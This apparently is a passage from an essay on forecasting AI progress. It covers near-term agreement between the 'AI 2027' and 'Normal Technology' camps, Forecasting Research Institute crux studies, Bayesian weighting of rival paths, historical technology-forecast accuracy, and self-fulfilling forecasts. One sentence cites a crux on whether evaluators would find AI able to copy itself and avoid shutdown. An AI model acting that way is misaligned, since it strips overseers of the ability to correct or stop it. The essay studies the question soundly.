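Planners may have to rely on short-range records anyway. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* argues that this is partly unavoidable, because few forecasters see many of their long-range questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to find the members of its LEAP panel who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and look at what else they believe. The panel answers new questions every month, which should eventually give a much less noisy measure of skill than 38 questions did.

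### Why rival paths look alike in the short run

People can expect human-level AI to arrive late without forecasting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that some people with late dates, including Ege Erdil, accept the fast benchmark trends but doubt that the scores show how close human-level AI is.

The people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* discovered how much they agreed about the near future when they tried to find disagreements. Some of them met at a workshop in July 2025 and spent two days looking for strongly held differences about the next few years, without success. In November they published Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists what both sides expect:

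- AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly on all the well-known ones by 2027 or 2028.
- AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

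The two sides disagree about what high benchmark scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think some benchmarks are an important guide to how soon AI will automate AI research. Benchmark scores can't settle this, because both sides expect them to be high.

The forecast about science now looks doubtful, three years before its deadline. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the essay appeared. A proof isn't quite a scientific discovery, and human researchers chose the problem, so both sides could argue that the forecast still stands. But if it has failed, it has failed for both sides, so the failure is no reason to prefer one account to the other.

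Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating loop. At the time of the essay, the two groups were still working together on measures that would tell their predicted futures apart before that point.

### Looking for questions that separate the paths

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call good short-range proxies for long-range outcomes elusive. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find some in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI might cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, and 11 who thought this very unlikely. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They read, argued on video calls and looked for cruxes,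 mostly questions that would resolve by 2030.

The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this movement had a cause other than the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

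The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

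The answer to a single question can still change one person's forecast a lot. For at least half of each group, the institute found a question at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause a catastrophe. As an example, it describes someone who puts the risk at 25%. Their forecast would drop to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

The gap is hard to narrow for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a worried person and a sceptic agree that some event has a 20% chance. These numbers are invented:

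| | Today | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Gap, in points | 24 | 40.8 | 19.8 |

The average gap afterwards is 0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8 = 24, the same as before. Both would learn from the event, but on average it would not bring them closer. Two people can expect an event to narrow their gap only if they disagree about how likely it is, and the rival camps agree about most near-term events.

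The worried group's best questions were mostly about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the assumption that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. But both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would beat people in more than 95% of economically important cognitive domains.

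A later pilot study by METR and the institute came nearer to the question of paths. They asked eight experts on AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029. This meant a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR reports these medians:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
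|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

This is a promising crux because one result would shrink the gap between experts and superforecasters from 12 points to 2.5. The experts barely moved, perhaps because they already expected that result, while the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate. But these figures apply only if AI succeeds, so they aren't comparable with the 5% above, which averages over both outcomes. METR warns that some results are fragile because the sample was small and some participants' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

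Both groups thought that a superhuman score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, would show very little. Many already expected AI to achieve it by 2027. In November 2026 METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate, so it may be clear well before 2029 whether progress reaches three times that rate.

An answer would not settle a larger disagreement. The researchers also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year or a disaster as bad as COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. This gap did not close when the forecasters supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst.

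### Updating the weights on three paths

Bayes' rule shows how much to update. Suppose a planner divides belief among three of the four accounts, leaving out normal technology because it is mostly about adoption. Suppose also that, by the end of 2027, AI beats human researchers on open-ended month-long projects. The planner multiplies each account's weight by the probability of that result under the account, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. All the numbers are illustrative.

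| Path | Weight before | Chance of the observation | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research first | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary jobs first | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.28 |
| Missing ideas | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.37, so the first weight becomes 0.24 / 0.37, or 0.65. If the observation is instead a high benchmark score that had probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 under the three paths, the weights become 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, close to their starting values. A forecaster could correctly predict many such scores without giving anyone much reason to favour one path.

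The update is fair only if supporters of each path say beforehand how likely they think the observation is. If those who think AI needs new ideas said afterwards that they had always given the observation a 0.4 chance, their path would keep a weight of 0.22 instead of falling to 0.07, and nobody could prove them wrong. Similarly, supporters of any account can now explain why the Navier–Stokes proof came before a good laundry robot, but an explanation thought up after the event shouldn't move the weights.

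Forecasters can also go wrong by counting one development twice. Applying the same chances to a second, similar result would raise the probability of the first path to 0.81, but this is correct only if, on each path, the first result doesn't make the second more likely. That condition fails when two benchmark scores rise because of the same training method.

Forecasters have shown that they can state their updates in advance. In 2025 the company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do molecular biology lab work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants recorded beforehand how each possible result would change their forecasts of biological risk. Their forecasts moved much closer together once they saw the result. But they also saw one another's forecasts, so some of the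 agreement may come from the conformity that affects Delphi panels.

### Technology forecasts that have had time to fail

Accounts of AI's path mostly concern future years, so older technology forecasts are easier to check. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate the list, and they judged that fewer than half had come true by then. The most accurate forecasts included the widespread business use of computers, and the least accurate included human hibernation.

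Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers a more charitable reading but concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener also offered odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, on a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the first list was likelier than that.

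Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior army scientists to rate each from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average rating was 0.76. But another study in their review, by Fye and colleagues, found that only 14% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded.

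Much of this difference may come from the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti counted a technology if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world by 2020, however early it had appeared. Fye and colleagues allowed an error, early or late, of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. If someone in 2000 forecast a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2010, Kott and Perconti would count a hit, while Fye and colleagues would count a miss because their window runs from 2014 to 2026.

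Both sets of long-range forecasts were more accurate about information than about physical things. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. The military forecasts averaged 0.87 for sensing, cyberwarfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

Of the 38 military forecasts about information, 36 were at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 about physical technology. If each of the 38 is paired with each of the 43, only one forecast came true in 528 of the pairs, and in 468 of those (89%) it was the one about information. So when forecasters give the two kinds of technology the same date, the one about information is more likely to arrive on time. In 2016, that would have been a reason to forecast laundry later and the Putnam earlier, but not by nearly enough to reverse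 their order.

Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are far from obvious. Albright suggested that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which made its progress easier to extrapolate.

Open Philanthropy concluded, with good reason, that it is hard to learn much from records like these. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, nobody recorded what an ordinary well-informed person would have guessed, and many forecasts were too vague to check, such as a 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines" by 2000. Wording may also explain part of the advantage of forecasts about information, since "pervasive business use of computers" is an easier forecast to satisfy than a working hibernation chamber.

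Kott and Perconti add that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. An account of the path can also fail by leaving out the capability that matters most.

People who examine futurists' records disagree about how good they are. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, had researchers score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and judged them neither great nor terrible. According to Linch (2022), in *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu replied that futurists' record is quite bad and counts against today's long-range forecasting.

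Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) is the most relevant study for choosing a path. Fewer than half of the American predictions he examined had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts in the technology did no better than anyone else, and predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Benchmark forecasts are about the technology, but much of the disagreement between the rival accounts is about its effects.

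### Combining methods that disagree

If track records don't show which forecaster or method to trust, planners have to combine several. Simple averaging works badly when methods assume different paths. If one model gives a median of 2029 because it assumes AI will automate research, and another gives 2061 because it assumes AI needs new ideas, the average is 2045, which fits neither. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise planners to identify the model of technological change behind each forecast instead of averaging them all.

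Planners can then combine probabilities, using the weights on the paths. Suppose the chance that AI automates most AI research before most office work is 0.9 if research comes first, 0.1 if ordinary jobs do, and 0.5 if AI needs new ideas. With the illustrative weights above, the overall chance is

0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.52

The observation about month-long projects raises it to 0.65. A planner should also keep the three separate figures, since 0.52 alone looks like a lack of knowledge.

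Forecasters don't need to give a method the same weight on every question. Dixon (2026), in *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, reviewed the forecasts of a British economic research institute and found that the value of models with explicit causes depended on what economists were forecasting and how far ahead. The institute's long-range forecasts of economic growth may have been poor because they were consistently too optimistic, which forecasters could correct by subtracting the usual error. AI forecasters could try the same, with separate corrections for benchmarks, revenue and robots, but they have far fewer resolved forecasts to estimate the errors from.

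Agreement between forecasting methods is also weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the signal. But survey respondents, traders and modellers saw the same language models improve, and many of them read one another's forecasts.

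### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues consider investment as a forecast. Large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, apparently because they expected it to pay off. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. But the companies that spend most also tend to predict AGI soonest, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. A company may also spend only because it fears falling behind.

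Spending can change the order in which capabilities arrive as well as the pace. Suppose automating office work takes 10 units of effort, automating AI research takes 12, and a company can put in 3 units a year. If it splits them evenly, it automates office work in 6.7 years and research in 8. If its leaders expect research to come first and give it 2 of the 3 units, the company automates research in 6 years and office work in 10. The leaders' prediction then comes true because they acted on it, and those who agreed with it will have an excellent record.

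A benchmark can mislead similarly. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Epoch AI notes that some people at AI companies have the job of raising SWE-bench scores. A forecaster who predicted high scores because companies would target the test could be right and still learn little about AI's programming ability in general.

Warnings can have the opposite effect and prevent what they predict. The three worried participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023 did so because policymakers had begun to pay attention. If forecasts of early AI hacking lead governments to fix software flaws quickly, fewer attacks may succeed, making the forecasters look too gloomy.

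Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. This separates what forecasters expect AI companies to build from what they expect governments to do about it. Only the forecasts for the choice that governments make can be scored, so a forecaster's record can't show how accurate the others were.
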